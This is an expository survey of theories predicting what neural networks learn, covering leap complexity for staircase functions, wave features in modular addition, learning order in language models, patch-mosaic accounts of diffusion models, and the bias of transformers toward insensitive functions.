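A linear network cannot learn that two inputs matter in combination. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, study combinations with inputs that are +1 or −1 at random. There are d inputs, and the answer depends on only four of them, but the network has to discover which. Compare these two functions:

g = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

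h = z₁z₂z₃z₄

The network can learn g one input at a time. Because z₁ alone is correlated with the answer, gradient descent soon finds it. Once some units respond to z₁, the term z₁z₂ gives them a clear signal about z₂, which then makes z₃ easier to find, and so on. The function h is parity again, so no single input, pair or triple is correlated with its answer, and the network has to find all four inputs together. At the start, the signal that points toward them is of order d^(−3/2), or about 0.001 when d is 100.

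Abbe and colleagues call g a staircase and measure the difference with a number they call the leap. To find it, put the terms of a function in the order that adds as few new inputs at a time as possible. The leap L is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds. It is 1 for g and 4 for h. They conjecture that the number of training steps grows as

d^max(L − 1, 1)

With 100 inputs, g takes on the order of 100 steps and h on the order of a million. Adding a term to a task can make it easier. For example, z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has a leap of 2 and takes on the order of 100 steps, because the network can learn z₁z₂ first and use it to learn z₁z₂z₃z₄.

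This difference does not appear in lazy training, because a method with a fixed kernel needs at least on the order of d⁴ examples or features, about 100 million here, to learn a function with a four-way product, whether or not the function also contains the easier terms. Features that change during training can therefore make the task much easier, but only if the function contains those terms.

Abbe and colleagues proved a version of their conjecture for two-layer networks on a special class of functions, with inputs drawn from a bell-shaped distribution and training simplified in several ways. Their evidence for the general claim is experimental. In one experiment, a network with 300 hidden units and 100 inputs learned the sum of the first input and the products of the first 5, the first 9 and the first 14 inputs. Its error fell in separate drops, one for each term, with long plateaus between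 them.

Calculating a leap requires the formula for the correct answers, which someone training a network on photographs does not have. The conjecture covers fully connected networks whose random initial weights treat all inputs alike, and Abbe and colleagues expect the same scaling for other architectures with sufficiently regular initial weights. If they are right, a forecaster can use the leap to judge which of two tasks is harder, but not to predict whether two such architectures will learn different rules.

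### Addition on a circle

The standard test case for deriving features is modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 23, the sum of 5 and 20 is 2. The network receives each number as a list of 23 entries, with a 1 at the number's position and 0 elsewhere, so nothing in the input indicates that 6 comes after 5.

When researchers examined trained networks, they found that the networks had placed the numbers around a circle and turned addition into rotation. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, give the most complete description. They trained a two-layer network with 512 ReLU units, and each unit's weights settled into waves of a single frequency k:

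input weight for number j = α cos(2πkj/23 + φ)

output weight for answer j = β cos(2πkj/23 + 2φ)

Between them, the units covered all 11 possible frequencies. The starting point of each unit's output wave was twice that of its input wave, which is what makes the addition work. The product of two cosines contains the cosine of the sum of their angles, so a unit that squares its total input produces a term with the angle 2πk(x + y)/23 + 2φ. (He and colleagues use squaring units in their proofs because they are simpler than ReLU.) The output weights compare this term with every possible answer z. Units with the same frequency have evenly spread values of φ, so most of the unwanted terms cancel when the network adds up the units. With ω = 2πk/23, what remains is proportional to

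Σ [2 cos ω(x + y − z) + cos ω(2x − z) + cos ω(2y − z)]

where the sum runs over the 11 frequencies. The waves reinforce one another only where the bracketed number is a multiple of 23. For 5 + 20, the score therefore has its highest peak at the correct answer, 2, and two peaks half as high at 10 and 17, which are twice 5 and twice 20. The wrong peaks never win, so the network is always right despite them.

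Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization*, derived the waves from the task and the architecture. The margin is the smallest gap, across all examples, between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong answer. Training on a classification loss keeps widening this gap even after the network classifies every example correctly, and a light penalty on large weights keeps the network from widening it just by scaling up its weights. Training should therefore end near the weights with the largest margin for their size. For two-layer networks with squaring units, Morwani and colleagues proved that in such a solution each unit has a single frequency and every frequency appears. Waves suit the task because modular addition looks the same after every number shifts by the same amount, and a wave keeps its frequency under such a shift.

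Researchers had already seen the waves in trained networks, so the proof did not forecast them. It still deserves some credit because it does not use the measured weights. But the theorists had to choose a measure of weight size, and He and colleagues point out that they chose a nonstandard one. The proof also describes only the end of training, not when the waves form or in what order.

A network that uses waves can still combine them in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found two methods in small transformers. "Clock" networks multiply the positions of the two numbers on the circle, which adds their angles. "Pizza" networks use the midpoint between the two positions, which one can see from

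½(cos A + cos B) = cos((A + B)/2) · cos((A − B)/2)

The midpoint depends on A + B, as it should, but it shrinks toward the center when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle. Using several frequencies makes up for this, because two numbers that are opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another. The researchers varied the amount of attention, from a plain average of the two numbers to ordinary attention, whose weights depend on the content. Networks with little attention tended toward the pizza method, and networks with full attention toward the clock. The architecture caused this difference, since the data were the same throughout, but the researchers found it by training the networks.

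McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that the different solutions belong to one family and carry out the same abstract algorithm. They argue that attention affects the details of the calculation more than the kind of feature the network learns. If they are right, whether the architecture changes what the network learns depends on how much detail one includes in describing the solution.

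### Which wave, and when

Chance also affects which features a network learns. A proof by He and colleagues shows that frequencies compete inside each unit during training, and the one that wins is the one that starts out largest and whose input and output waves start out best aligned. The distribution of the initial weights is therefore enough to predict that a unit will end up with a single wave, but predicting its frequency requires the actual initial values.

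Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, offer a general procedure for working out which feature comes next. It applies to two-layer networks with very small initial weights. Every unit is dormant at first, meaning that its weights are too small to affect the output noticeably. While dormant, each unit turns toward the direction in which its utility is highest:

utility = average of (unit's output × remaining error)

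A dormant unit grows faster when its utility is higher. When one becomes large enough to matter, it joins the active units, which then adjust together until they have reduced the loss as far as they can. The remaining error gives each dormant unit a new utility, and the cycle repeats. In the simplest case, the time a unit takes to become active is proportional to the logarithm of one over its starting size, so a unit that starts at 0.001 takes three times as long as one that starts at 0.1.

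For linear networks, the procedure reproduces the modes of Saxe and colleagues. For modular addition, it predicts that the network learns the waves in order from largest coefficient to smallest. A coefficient measures how strongly a frequency is present in the pattern that encodes the numbers. The usual encoding, a single 1 among zeros, contains every frequency equally, so the initial weights determine which the network learns first. With an uneven encoding, the data determine the order. Kunin and colleagues report that the predicted order, timing and size of the drops in loss match experiments. They have proved that the procedure agrees with gradient descent for a very simple linear network in which each input has its own pair of weights, but there is no general proof yet.

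Some features do not even require a neural network. Simon and colleagues describe an approximate rule for the first-layer weights W of a trained network:

WᵀW ∝ average of ∇ₓf(x) ∇ₓf(x)ᵀ

The right-hand side is the table that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues calculated for untrained networks, but calculated after training. Recursive feature machines turn this rule into a learning method. They fit a kernel predictor, calculate the table, stretch the input along the directions that affected the output most, and fit again. *K-Inverse-RFM* (Pasternak, 2025) reports that these machines reproduce many of the features that networks learn. On modular arithmetic, they did worse than networks when some training labels were wrong or some inputs were rare, though transforming the labels closed much of the gap. The machines have no layers, so layers can't be essential to the features that the machines share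 with a network.

### The order of learning on real data

Theorists describe photographs by their statistics because nobody has a formula like g or h for them. The mean is the average value of each pixel, the covariance measures how pairs of pixels vary together, and higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once. If photographs labeled "cow" are greener on average than the others, the two groups have different means. Describing an outline takes higher-order statistics because an outline involves many pixels.

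In *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data*, Üre, Demir and Doğan (2026) tested the order with artificial data whose higher-order statistics they could adjust. They trained a two-layer network to tell these data from bell-shaped noise. During training, they also tested it on a simplified version of the data with the same mean and covariance but no higher-order structure. A network that uses only means and covariances should do equally well on both versions, and a gap should open when it starts using higher-order statistics. The network relied on the low-order statistics first and used the higher-order ones later. The researchers got the same order with artificial pictures of T-shirts from a generator trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing photographs. Üre and colleagues cite several earlier studies with this result, including *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*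 (2024).

A forecaster can measure means and covariances without building a network, so this prediction comes almost entirely from the data. It suggests that a classifier would learn the greenness of the cow photographs before the cow's outline. Convolution might change that order, and the experiments by Üre and colleagues can't rule this out because they used only fully connected networks.

An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and its frequency in a large text is easy to count. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found that language models learn the statistics of short n-grams before those of longer ones. A table of word-pair frequencies therefore roughly predicts how a model will behave early in training, but it is a very poor guide to what the model will be able to do later.

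Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for an order in which language models learn skills. They gave 91 small tasks to copies of ten models saved at about 20 points during training. The models had between 410 million and 13 billion weights and came from four families with different training data. Fifty-three tasks were simple, such as copying a word, putting it in uppercase or naming a country's capital. Each of the other 38 chained simple tasks together, for example turning "run" into "RUNNING". They counted a skill as learned once accuracy passed 80%.

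The models learned the skills in a similar order, starting with copying, then changes of case, grammatical changes such as plurals, translation and finally the harder combinations. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between orders averaged 0.81 and never fell below 0.64. The agreement dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues instead counted a skill as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score. They argue that this measure is misleading, because a weak model can reach a fraction of a poor best score without having learned the task. That is a fair point, but under the fixed threshold, skills that a model never learned share last place, so two models that fail at the same tasks will appear to agree.

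Models learned the combined task no earlier than either of its parts in 54 of 76 cases. In a random order without ties, the combined task would come last about a third of the time, or in about 25 cases. But predicting the order better than chance doesn't require a theory of neural networks, since a model that can't put words in capitals can hardly produce "RUNNING". More surprisingly, models learned the combined task before one of its parts in 19 cases and before both in three. All three involved giving the first letter of a word.

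Liu and colleagues also estimated the learning curve of a combined task without testing the model on it during training. They averaged the model's internal activity while it did the task correctly, found other tasks with similar activity, and combined those tasks' learning curves. The estimates accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the model. Using only simple tasks for comparison increased the average error by 13.5 percentage points. The method requires a model that can already do the task, so it can reconstruct a training run but not forecast one.

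The common order could help a developer forecast the next model of the same kind, because they could expect copying before translation without any theory. The order may come from the architecture, from what all large text collections share, or from some tasks simply being harder. The study can't separate these explanations, because all ten models are transformers and their training texts differ in mixture but still have much in common.

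### Learning mechanics and its missing half

Simon and colleagues see work on deep linear networks, kernels, staircases and modular addition as part of an emerging science they call learning mechanics. They compare these solvable cases to the hydrogen atom, which is far simpler than most matter but taught physicists what to look for. They want a theory that starts from the equations of training and makes quantitative predictions that simple experiments can check.

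The theory of feature learning is incomplete. Deep linear networks can learn only linear functions, and kernel methods cannot build new features. Theorists have solved a few models without either limit, including those for modular addition, but each covers a narrow kind of task, and no common framework joins them.

The largest gap is the lack of an exact description of natural data such as photographs and text. Every successful derivation above began with an exact description of the task: a table of correlations for Saxe and colleagues, a formula for Abbe and colleagues, and the frequencies in an encoding for Kunin and colleagues. Simon and colleagues ask whether a small set of statistics might be enough to determine what a network learns from natural data, and whether this set differs between models or between stages of training. Some skeptics say the field needs a theory of data instead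 of a theory of deep learning, while Simon and colleagues argue that it needs both.

The solved cases partly support the skeptics. In most of them, the data determined which features appeared, while the architecture determined how fast they grew and whether they appeared one at a time. However, theorists mostly chose networks that treat all inputs alike, so any bias toward particular inputs had to come from the data. Convolutional networks do not treat all inputs alike, and the experiments on neural anisotropy directions found that their architecture can determine whether they learn a pattern at all.

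Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are more critical of the field, arguing that researchers describe trained models in great detail but rarely predict before training what a model will do, with the loss as the main exception. They would measure progress by three abilities: predicting a property of a model from its training setup, intervening when training goes wrong, and designing training to produce a chosen property. They also note that a curve fitted to past runs can predict well without explaining anything. The account of modular addition is unusually good by that standard because it both predicts and explains the features, but the task doesn't require a neural network.

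Learning mechanics may not be the right tool for predicting whether a network will learn grass or cows. Simon and colleagues expect it to describe mainly aggregate quantities, such as the loss. They leave the meaning of individual features largely to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, and they list the definition of a feature among their open problems. For modular addition, mathematicians had defined waves long before neural networks, but nobody can write down a function of pixel values that tells dogs from cats. Simon and colleagues remark that this difficulty is why people invented deep learning.

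## How closely do locality and symmetry predict what an image generator makes?

Theories of feature learning need an exact description of the data, and for image generators the training images can serve as that description. Theorists have used them to calculate, pixel by pixel, the individual pictures that some trained networks produce.

### From noise to a picture

These theories concern diffusion models, which make images by removing noise. Training takes a clean image x and adds noise to it:

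z = x + σε

Here ε is a fresh random number for every pixel, and σ sets the amount of noise. (Many models also dim the image as they add noise, which only changes the scale.) The network receives z and σ and outputs D(z), an estimate of the clean image. The loss is the squared difference between D(z) and x. Training repeats this for many images and noise levels, from faint grain to noise that hides the image completely.

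Generation starts from pure noise at a large σ. Each step runs the network and moves the picture a little toward the estimate:

z(new) = D(z) + (σ(new)/σ) · (z − D(z))

Lowering σ from 10 to 9, for example, moves z a tenth of the way. The early estimates are blurry and close to the average training image, and they sharpen as the noise falls. In this version of the procedure, only the starting noise is random, so researchers can give a theory and a network the same starting noise and compare the finished pictures.

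### Why a perfect network would only copy

For a finite training set, the estimate with the lowest possible loss has a simple formula. It is an average of the training images, weighted by how likely each is to have produced z:

D(z) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The weights add up to 1, and ‖z − xᵢ‖² is the squared distance between the noisy picture and training image i. Suppose there are two training images, at squared distances of 100 and 110. When σ is 10, their weights are 51% and 49%. When σ is 1, they are 99.3% and 0.7%. Each step toward the nearer image also increases its weight, which pulls the next step more strongly toward it. The process therefore ends at one of the training images.

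Real diffusion models make new pictures, so they must fall short of the lowest possible loss, but in a way that still gives sensible results. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) trace this shortfall to two properties of convolution.

### Pictures assembled from patches

One property is locality, which means that each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input because the filters are small. The other is translation equivariance, a symmetry in which shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

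Kamb and Ganguli asked which denoiser has the lowest loss among those that obey both limits. The squared error is a sum over pixels, so they could solve for each pixel separately. If the estimate for pixel q may depend only on the patch z(q) around it, and the same rule must apply at every position, the best estimate is

D(z) at q = Σ w(p) · (center pixel of p), with w(p) proportional to exp(−‖z(q) − p‖² / 2σ²)

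where p runs over every patch of that size, from every position in every training image. This is the copying formula again, but each pixel now has its own weights. One corner of the picture can move toward a patch of one training image while the opposite corner moves toward a patch of another.

With the symmetry alone, a denoiser could produce only shifted copies of the training images. With locality alone, it could combine patches from different training images, but each patch would have to stay in its original position. With both limits, any patch can go anywhere except near the border. Most convolutional networks surround the image with zeros, which lets them detect how close a patch is to the edge, so they fill edges only with patches from the edges of training images and corners only with patches from corners.

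Kamb and Ganguli also proved that, if the process settles, every pixel in the finished picture equals the center of the training patch that most resembles the patch around that pixel. They call such a picture a patch mosaic.

Their simplest example has just two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of three by three pixels. If black is −1 and white is +1, both formulas reduce to

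D = tanh(S/σ²)

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. For the copying denoiser, S is the sum of all pixel values in the noisy picture. For the local one, it is the sum of the nine values around the pixel in question. Suppose σ² is 4, the whole picture sums to 20, and two distant patches sum to 2 and −2. The copying denoiser estimates almost exactly 1 everywhere, so the picture turns white. The local denoiser estimates 0.46 at the center of one patch and −0.46 at the center of the other, so one area starts to turn white and the other black.

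In the finished picture, each pixel must have the majority color of its own patch. A stripe two pixels wide passes, because the patch around each of its pixels has six pixels of the stripe's color and three of the other. A line one pixel wide fails, and so does the corner of a black square, which has four black pixels in its patch and five white. If a picture is 12 pixels wide and its edges wrap around, 322 patterns of vertical stripes pass, not counting the two training images. The number grows exponentially with the picture's width.

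### The match with trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli trained two convolutional networks on four datasets of small images. The ResNet had eight layers and a receptive field of at most 17 by 17 pixels. The U-Net, which shrinks the image and then enlarges it, had a receptive field larger than the whole image. For each network and dataset, they gave the network and the theory the same 100 noise inputs and computed r² between the two finished pictures from each input, where 1 is a perfect match. The table gives the median r² for the theory and for the copying denoiser.

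| Dataset | ResNet, local theory | ResNet, copying | U-Net, local theory | U-Net, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles) | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The networks removed the noise in 150 steps and the theory in 20. When the networks also used 20 steps, agreement was lower in most cases, for example 0.82 for the U-Net on CIFAR10, and nobody has explained why. The U-Net's agreement of 0.90 on faces comes from the version of the theory in which patches stay in place. Agreement was 0.85 when patches could move freely.

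The theory even reproduces particular mistakes. Networks trained on clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs, and the theory predicted the extra leg from the same noise. Late in the process, each pixel depends on a patch less than about five pixels wide, so part of the picture can become a leg regardless of how many legs there already are.

Attention breaks the assumption of locality, but Kamb and Ganguli still compared their theory with an existing U-Net that had attention layers and was trained on CIFAR10. The median r² was about 0.77, compared with 0.48 for copying. In the most common kind of result, the network seemed to have turned part of the theory's mosaic into a recognizable object and smoothed the background.

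### One setting taken from the trained network

The formula doesn't specify the patch size, and the right size changes as the noise falls. To find it, Kamb and Ganguli ran the trained network on separate noise inputs, compared its output at every step with the theory's output for a range of patch sizes, and took the median of the best-fitting sizes. The patches start large and shrink to three by three. Kamb and Ganguli write that they have "no a-priori method" for predicting these sizes.

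The results for the ResNets and U-Nets are therefore best called conditional predictions rather than forecasts. Given the training images and the network's patch sizes, the theory predicts what the network will make from any noise. The calibration can't account for the match, because it supplies only one number per noise level, while a single CIFAR10 picture has 3,072 values and the theory had to reproduce 100 new pictures. The test with attention came closer to a forecast. It used patch sizes from the CIFAR10 ResNet, so nothing had been fitted to the network under test, and the match was correspondingly weaker.

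### Deriving the patches from the data

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, calculated the missing sizes from the training images and concluded that convolution is not the cause of locality. Their starting point is the Wiener filter, the best denoiser among those that only take weighted sums of pixels. It splits the noisy picture into the principal directions of the data and keeps a share of each:

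share kept = v / (v + σ²)

where v is the variance of the training images along that direction. Directions in which images vary much more than the noise pass through almost unchanged, and the filter suppresses the rest.

An example with two neighboring pixels shows how locality follows. Suppose each has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Their sum varies a lot (v = 1.9) and their difference very little (v = 0.1). When σ is 1, the filter estimates a pixel by giving weight 0.37 to the pixel itself and 0.28 to its neighbor. When σ is 0.1, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04. If the pixels were uncorrelated, the neighbor's weight would be zero at every σ. In photographs, correlation is strongest between nearby pixels, so even without convolution the filter uses a wide neighborhood at high noise and a narrow one at low noise.

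Trained networks show the same pattern. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) measured how sensitive an output pixel is to each input pixel, and found that the sensitivity was mostly local but spread wider as noise increased. Lukoianov and colleagues later mapped this sensitivity for a U-Net and for a diffusion transformer, which has no built-in locality. On CIFAR10, the two networks' maps looked alike and resembled the filter's. On centered faces, the map varied with the pixel's position and could link one eye to the other, so a square patch no longer described it.

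They then tried to give a convolutional network a sensitivity of their choosing. They added a faint letter W, in a random color, to every CIFAR10 image and trained a new U-Net. The theory says how much of the W the filter should keep at each noise level:

share kept = ng² / (ng² + 3σ²)

where n is the number of pixels in the W and g is its strength. With 100 pixels and a strength of 0.1, the share would be 97% at σ = 0.1, 25% at σ = 1 and 4% at σ = 3. A W-shaped pattern did appear in the network's sensitivity map at the lower noise levels, where the theory predicts it. Anyone could have made this calculation before training, so it qualifies as a forecast, though only of which input pixels the network would use.

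To predict whole pictures, Lukoianov and colleagues kept the patch formula but replaced each square with the pixels to which the Wiener filter gives enough weight. They dropped the symmetry because shifted patches did not help. They compared the results with those of a U-Net without attention, averaging r² over 128 pictures.

| Method | CIFAR10 | CelebA-HQ (faces) | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the training images | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
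| Square patches | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Wiener filter alone | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Patches from the Wiener filter | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second U-Net with other initial weights | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones because the networks, the number of steps and the version of r² differ. This r² is negative when a prediction is worse than using the average value everywhere. The rankings within the table are more informative. Patches derived from the data did better than square ones on all three datasets. In the revised results, square patches slightly outperform the plain filter on faces, although the paper's introduction says the filter outperforms all earlier patch methods. A second U-Net matched the first far better than any formula did, especially on MNIST, so data and architecture together determine much that the formulas don't predict.

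The new method also needs a threshold for "enough weight". In the main comparison, the threshold was 2% of the largest weight for CIFAR10 and faces and 0.5% for MNIST. In a separate test on CIFAR10, thresholds from 0.5% to 15% gave r² values between 0.40 and 0.77, with the best at 5%. A true forecast would require choosing the threshold without looking at the trained network, but that is a much smaller problem than having no way to predict the patch sizes.

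### Both accounts in one formula

*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) showed that the two theories are versions of the same calculation. Each version specifies which input pixels to compare with the training images, which output pixels each comparison determines, and which images or patches to average. One theory compares squares of pixels and averages patches from all positions, while the other compares the pixels selected by the Wiener filter and averages over images without shifting them.

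Both either count a pixel fully or ignore it. Niedoba and colleagues allowed graded weights and adjusted them to imitate a network trained on CIFAR10. This reduced the error of all three earlier methods they tried, mostly at intermediate noise levels. When they started from the thresholded Wiener selections, the adjusted weights again faded gradually with distance, much like the original Wiener filter, which supports the statistical account of the patches' shape. But the adjustment requires a trained network, so the result is less of a prediction than those of the earlier methods.

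### What would separate architecture from data?

On ordinary photographs, the two explanations are hard to tell apart because small filters and correlated neighboring pixels both lead to local patches. The similarity between the U-Net and the transformer shows that convolution isn't necessary for locality, but not that the data are sufficient. Lukoianov and colleagues found that the copying denoiser, which depends on the same images, resembles trained networks in its sensitivity only at high noise. Pixel correlations produce locality only in a learner that behaves somewhat like a linear filter between its training images. Both networks apparently behave this way, but the theory assumes this instead of deriving it.

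One way to separate the causes is to keep the architecture fixed and change the data, as in the experiment with the W. That experiment shows that data can make a U-Net's sensitivity non-local, but the U-Net's design allowed this because its receptive field covers the whole image. The eight-layer ResNet could not have connected parts of the W that lay outside its 17-pixel receptive field, however strongly they were correlated in the data.

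The opposite approach is to keep the data and change the architecture. Kamb and Ganguli made the edges of a ResNet wrap around instead of padding them with zeros, so the network no longer had information about where in the picture a pixel was. Trained on the same digits, it produced texture-like patterns with fewer recognizable digits, as did the theory's predictions. Allowing patches to move raised the theory's median r² for this network from 0.36 to 0.77. On faces, the U-Net made better-structured pictures than the ResNet from the same noise, plausibly because of its wider receptive field.

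*Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from models with different architectures, all trained on the same 1,000 faces. The models generated different kinds of images, and according to the paper, neither the dataset's statistics nor locality alone can explain the differences. In other experiments, different architectures produced nearly identical images, so the effect of architecture must depend on the conditions. Training methods can matter too. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) shows mathematically that hiding parts of the images during training weakens some of the correlations that the statistical account treats as the source of locality.

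A sharper test would apply one fixed shuffle to the pixels of every training image. Correlated pixels would then lie far apart, but the Wiener filter would perform exactly as before, with its weights shuffled in the same way. If only correlations matter, a U-Net trained on the shuffled images should make equally good pictures once the shuffle is reversed. If convolution matters, the U-Net's pictures should get worse, but a fully connected network's should not. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues ran a similar test on classifiers, the convolutional networks became much less accurate.

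## Which rules does attention make easy or hard to learn?

A convolutional filter combines neighboring pixels whatever they show. An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, uses the input to calculate how much each part of it should contribute. To study which rules this makes easy to learn, researchers have mostly used strings of zeros and ones, where they know the correct rule exactly.

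### Attention on three tokens

A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as words or digits, and represents each one by a vector, which is a list of numbers. Take the input 1 0 1. To update the last token, an attention layer calculates a query vector from it and a key vector from each of the three tokens. Multiplying the query with each key gives three scores, and exponentials turn the scores into weights that add up to 1:

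weight(j) = exp(score(j)) / Σ exp(score(k))

The layer then calculates a value from each token and outputs the weighted average of these values. Suppose the value is +1 for a one and −1 for a zero. With equal scores, every weight is 1/3 and the output is 1/3, which is positive because the ones outnumber the zeros. If ones score 2 and zeros score 0, the weights are 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47, and the output rises to 0.87.

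This calculation doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, so the input 0 1 1 gives the same output at the last token. Designers therefore usually add a position encoding, a vector that depends only on the token's place in the string, to each token's vector. The scores can then depend on position too. If the first place scores 5 and the others 0, the first token gets 99% of the weight and the layer in effect copies the first digit.

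A single attention layer can compare the numbers of ones and zeros, or look up one digit. It is less suited to parity, the task of saying whether the number of ones is odd. In a string of 100 digits with equal attention weights, flipping one digit shifts the average by only 0.02 but always changes the correct answer.

### Transformers against recurrent networks

Average sensitivity, written S(f) for a function f, measures this difference. It is the chance that flipping one randomly chosen digit changes the answer. For the majority of three digits, no single flip changes the answer for 000 or 111, and two of the three possible flips change it for each of the other six strings. The average is 1.5 flips out of 3, or 50%. With 101 digits it is only 8%, because a flip matters only when the vote is almost tied. Parity has a sensitivity of 100% at every length.

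In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read a string one token at a time and update a memory at each step. When the researchers drew the weights uniformly between −10 and 10, untrained transformers computed much less sensitive functions than untrained LSTMs. With ordinary initial weights, both had low sensitivity, though the transformers' was somewhat lower. The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 1,000 strings with random labels. Both fitted every label, but the transformers ended with less sensitive functions.

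This led them to try tasks of low and high sensitivity, with 30,000 training strings of 40 digits.

| Task | Average sensitivity | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 digits | 100% | Struggled even to fit the training strings | Generalized easily |
| Parity of 4 of the 40 digits | 10% | Generalized well | Fitted the training strings, but stayed near 50% on new ones |

The two architectures got opposite results on the same data, in the direction that measurements on untrained networks had suggested. But Bhattamishra and colleagues say the low-sensitivity bias doesn't directly explain the transformers' success on the 4-digit parity. Full parity also suits a recurrent network for another reason, which is that the network only has to store one bit and flip it whenever it reads a 1. The two architectures performed similarly on versions of these tasks with strings of varying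 length, and transformers did not learn less sensitive functions when classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The transformers failed too when the strings had 100 digits and only five were relevant.

### Representable but hard to find

Transformers fail at parity even though some setting of their weights computes it. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak built by hand a transformer that computes parity, but found that gradient descent did not reach such a solution.

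*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains the gap between what the architecture can represent and what it learns. One digit has a tiny effect on an average over a long string, so later parts of the network must magnify this effect by a factor that grows with the string's length. Layer normalization can do this because it divides a layer's activity by its spread, and dividing by 0.001 is the same as multiplying by 1,000. But it also magnifies the effect of any small error in the weights.

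They turned this into a theorem. Take a transformer that computes f with outputs of +1 and −1, and change its weights by a small random amount. For long strings, and apart from a term that vanishes as the network gets wider,

average squared change in the output ≥ S(f)

no matter how small the change in the weights is. For parity the right-hand side is 1, the same error as always answering 0. For majority it shrinks toward zero as strings get longer, so the theorem sets no obstacle. The weights that compute parity therefore lie in sharp minima, narrow pits in the loss that a slight step in almost any direction leaves. Random initial weights rarely land in such a pit. A network that lands slightly off its bottom may still be right on short strings, but it will fail on long enough ones.

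To test this, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on four functions (parity, majority, the mean and the first digit) at lengths from 4 to 30. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for the other three. In training runs on 25-digit parity, the loss dropped suddenly when sharpness jumped. They also trained transformers on only some of the answers to random functions of ten digits. The functions that the transformers learned were less sensitive than the true ones and had flatter minima.

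Researchers already knew that parity was hard for transformers, so most of the evidence for the theory comes from these new measurements. The theory has gaps as a forecasting tool because its theorem concerns the limit of very long strings, covers only transformers in which every token can attend to every other, and describes the loss surface without proving where gradient descent will go.

### Noise, and more data than the training budget can use

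A preference for insensitive functions should help when labels contain errors, because memorizing scattered errors requires a sensitive one. Bhattamishra and colleagues flipped 5% to 20% of the training labels for the 4-digit parity, and the transformers still classified every clean test string correctly. *Trapped by simplicity*, a 2026 paper, reports that when the errors are in the input digits instead, transformers learn some functions but not others, and argues that the low-sensitivity bias causes the failures. LSTMs generally failed on the noisy-input data.

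In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared transformers with plain fully connected networks on parity over about half the digits of a short string. Many runs included some wrong labels. The transformers tolerated these better, while the plain networks often memorized them. But the transformers coped worse with longer strings, even when every label was correct.

When training was limited to 10,000 steps, more data helped the plain network but hurt the transformer. With 8,000 examples, both reliably learned strings of up to 16 digits. With 80,000, the plain network reached 22 digits, but the transformer's accuracy on its 18-digit training examples fell from 89% to 51%. Paren found that the larger dataset slowed training down. When the number of steps grew in proportion to the data, the transformer learned the 18-digit task perfectly from 80,000 examples. Predicting whether a transformer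 will learn a rule like this therefore requires knowing the training budget and dataset size as well as the architecture.

In the noise comparison, some of the transformers' tolerance for wrong labels may come from their size and training rather than from attention. They had about 35 times as many weights as the plain networks, and they were trained with dropout and weight decay, two common protections against memorizing that the plain networks lacked.

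### A programming language for what transformers learn

The best-developed forecast about transformers concerns whether a network that learned a task from short strings will also be right on longer ones. Short strings alone can't identify the intended rule, because many rules agree on every string of up to 50 symbols but differ on some longer strings. The forecast predicts whether the network will learn the intended one.

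It relies on C-RASP, a small programming language in which the main operation is counting. At each position i, a program can check which symbol is there and count the positions up to i that satisfy some condition. It can also add, subtract and compare counts, and combine true-or-false results. The answer for the whole string is the result at the last position. Majority takes three lines:

ones(i) = number of positions j ≤ i that hold a 1

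zeros(i) = number of positions j ≤ i that hold a 0

answer(i) = ones(i) > zeros(i)

On the input 1 0 1 it runs like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ones | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| zeros | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| answer | yes | no | yes |

An attention layer with equal weights can also count, because its average over the first i positions is a count divided by i. A C-RASP program is also the same for every input length. The hypothesis is that a transformer will generalize to longer inputs if and only if the task has a C-RASP program.

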